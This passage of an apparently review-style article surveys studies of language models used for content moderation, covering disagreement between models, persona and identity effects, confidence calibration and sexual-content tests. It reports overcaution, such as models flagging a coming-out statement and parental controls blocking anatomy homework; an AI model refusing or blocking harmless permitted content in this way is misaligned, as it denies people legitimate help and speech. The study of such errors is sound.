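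This weakens the audit's main conclusion, that operators can correct a system only if its policy is visible in the prompt. Without OpenAI's service, ShieldGemma is the only moderation system whose policy Chance and Chang changed. They count Llama Guard 3 among the systems that cannot be corrected and whose criteria are least visible, but its definitions are public and its list of hazards is part of its prompt, so they could have tried editing that list.

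These models all date from about 2024. Newer ones may be better at recognising friendly use from the wording, but they can't tell who wrote a text that gives no clue to its author. Chance and colleagues had their annotators decide whether to report each post, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not. For the racist and homophobic slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers annotators gave when they supposed the author was outside the group. A platform could give a language model the conversation and the author's earlier posts along with the post itself, with some loss of privacy, but the audit did not test this.

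### Different verdicts on the same text

A platform that replaces Perspective also has to choose among models that disagree. *Model-Dependent Moderation* compared the scores that seven systems gave to identical hateful sentences about 125 groups. For 98 of the groups, the systems' average scores varied widely, with a standard deviation above 0.2. Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.94 on Mistral's moderation service and 0.42 on OpenAI's. This gap exaggerates the disagreement, because OpenAI's service appears to flag texts from about 0.40 and Mistral's only from about 0.63. Different thresholds cannot explain the disagreement over praise containing racist slurs, such as a sentence that refers to a group by a slur and calls all its members great people. When the slurs were against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences from 0.86 to nearly 1, while OpenAI's service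 scored them from 0.02 to 0.14.

The same model can also judge a text differently depending on the persona it is given. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) had models judge the same texts while playing people with different political views. On one hate speech data set, agreement (average kappa) between personas with different ideologies was 0.69 to 0.73. On another, called CAD, it was 0.39 to 0.48. But personas with the same ideology reached only 0.56 to 0.59 on CAD, so much of the disagreement there did not come from differences in ideology. An operator who begins a prompt by describing the moderator may change the decisions without meaning to.

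Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, added markers of a speaker's identity to texts and found that models sometimes reversed their hate speech labels. The frequency of reversals varied with the speaker's ethnicity, and larger models reversed their labels less often. Changing a label because of the speaker's identity may be right when the text uses a reclaimed slur, but it would be discriminatory when the text is a threat.

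The layout of a policy also affects accuracy. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) reports that clearly structured prompts were the most accurate in its tests and wordy ones the least. Adding more of the actual policy helped on average, though not equally for every category. Two prompts with similar overall accuracy did well on different categories. An operator who tidies up a prompt and checks only overall accuracy could therefore miss that the model has become worse at classifying hate speech, for example.

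These tests are almost all in English. In other languages, OpenAI's o3 had trouble with SEAHateCheck's colloquial sentences, and GPT-5.1 produced many false positives on the random tweets that Tonneau and colleagues used.

### Whether a model's confidence can be trusted

If a model's confidence scores showed where it was likely to be wrong, the operator could send those cases to a person. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this with about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety data sets. The items range from implicit hate to dangerous requests and immoral acts, so the results are not specific to hate speech. The last column shows the model's error rate on the remaining items after a person takes over the half with the lowest confidence.

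| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | All errors | Errors in the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 14.4% | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 46.4% | – |

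Llama 3.1 and Mistral both flagged a person's statement that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. OLMo did not flag a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

Having people review the half of decisions each model was least confident about cut the error rate by about two-thirds for Qwen and by less than a quarter for OLMo. Every model still made some confident errors, which reviewers would not see. Gemma was wrong on about one in twelve of its most confident decisions. This kind of review also requires people to read half of all items, far more than a large platform could manage.

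All six of the general models whose probabilities Hu could measure were overconfident. Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence by converting each probability to log odds, dividing by a number T and converting the result back to a probability. The best T for Llama 3.1 was 9, so a decision made with 99% confidence (log odds of 4.6) should have had only about 62%. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but it didn't change any decisions or the order of the items, so the same mistakes stay at the top of the ranking.

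Hu also asked the models to rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. These ratings matched accuracy better than the uncorrected probabilities, but were less useful for identifying likely errors. An operator should therefore use the probabilities, where the service provides them, to decide what a person checks.

Models built for moderation flagged a smaller share of harmless items than the general models, which averaged 33%, though Llama 3.1 alone raises that average by about ten points. The moderation models also missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm.

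Hu calculates that OLMo's errors would do the least damage of any general model's when at most 5% of items are harmful, because it raises few false alarms. But at 5%, OLMo would make about 12 errors per 100 items, while a program that flagged nothing would make five. If both kinds of error are equally serious, even a cautious model can therefore do worse than no filter on a site where violations are rare. Hu's harmless items include many chosen to resemble harmful ones, so OLMo would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary posts.

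Hu reworded the policy for four models on three data sets, and the main kind of error stayed the same in 11 of the 12 combinations. But swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the main kind of error in four cases, all with Gemma or OLMo.

### Sexual content: few tests

Researchers have tested language models on hate speech far more than on sex education, health advice or fiction. *Model-Dependent Moderation*, for example, leaves sexual content to later work.

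The categories can cause errors. *BingoGuard* (2025) divides sexual content into four levels of severity. The lowest covers statistics and the names of body parts, and the second covers personal experiences, including trauma and ways of coping with it. The third includes both condom advertisements and sexual fantasies, and the most severe covers graphic scenes and the sale of sex. An operator can therefore allow a support group while blocking erotica, but a cut-off that blocks sexual fantasies also blocks condom advertisements.

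*SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that read a policy from the prompt, includes many of the hard cases that older filters got wrong, such as a school lesson on sexual health, questions for a therapy session, a leaflet on contraception and a love scene in a novel. The right answer can depend on the policy, since a scene that suits a fiction site may not suit a school.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) reports that this finished product blocked harmless questions about anatomy homework and historical analysis that quoted slurs. Sensitive keywords caused the most overblocking, even when the purpose was plainly educational. The controls also let through a little borderline sexual text that avoided explicit words, and some health advice unsuitable for children. Word filters make the same two kinds of error, apparently on a larger scale.

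For fiction, *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) examined what Claude and GPT-4o write about books that people have tried to remove from American libraries and schools. The models mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of their answers about these books, although only an estimated 60% to 70% of the books contain any, compared with an estimated 5% of books without such restrictions. The paper treats the excess as an exaggeration of the difference between the two groups. If the true share is 65%, the predicted rate of mentions is 65% + γ × (65% − 5%), where γ measures the exaggeration. This gives 78% for Claude (γ = 0.22) and 97% for GPT-4o (γ = 0.53).

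According to the paper, these predictions are close to the observed rates, but if γ was fitted to those rates, the match is not independent evidence. Some answers may also have mentioned sex only because it was the reason for a complaint, which would be accurate. If the models do assume that a restricted book is sexual, a school that used one to screen its library could repeat the original complaints as if they were facts about the books.

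None of these studies tests sexual content with pairs of similar texts, as HateCheck does for hate speech. A clinic's description of an examination and a pornographic story could share most of their vocabulary. Running such pairs under several written policies would test whether a model follows the policy or reacts to the words.
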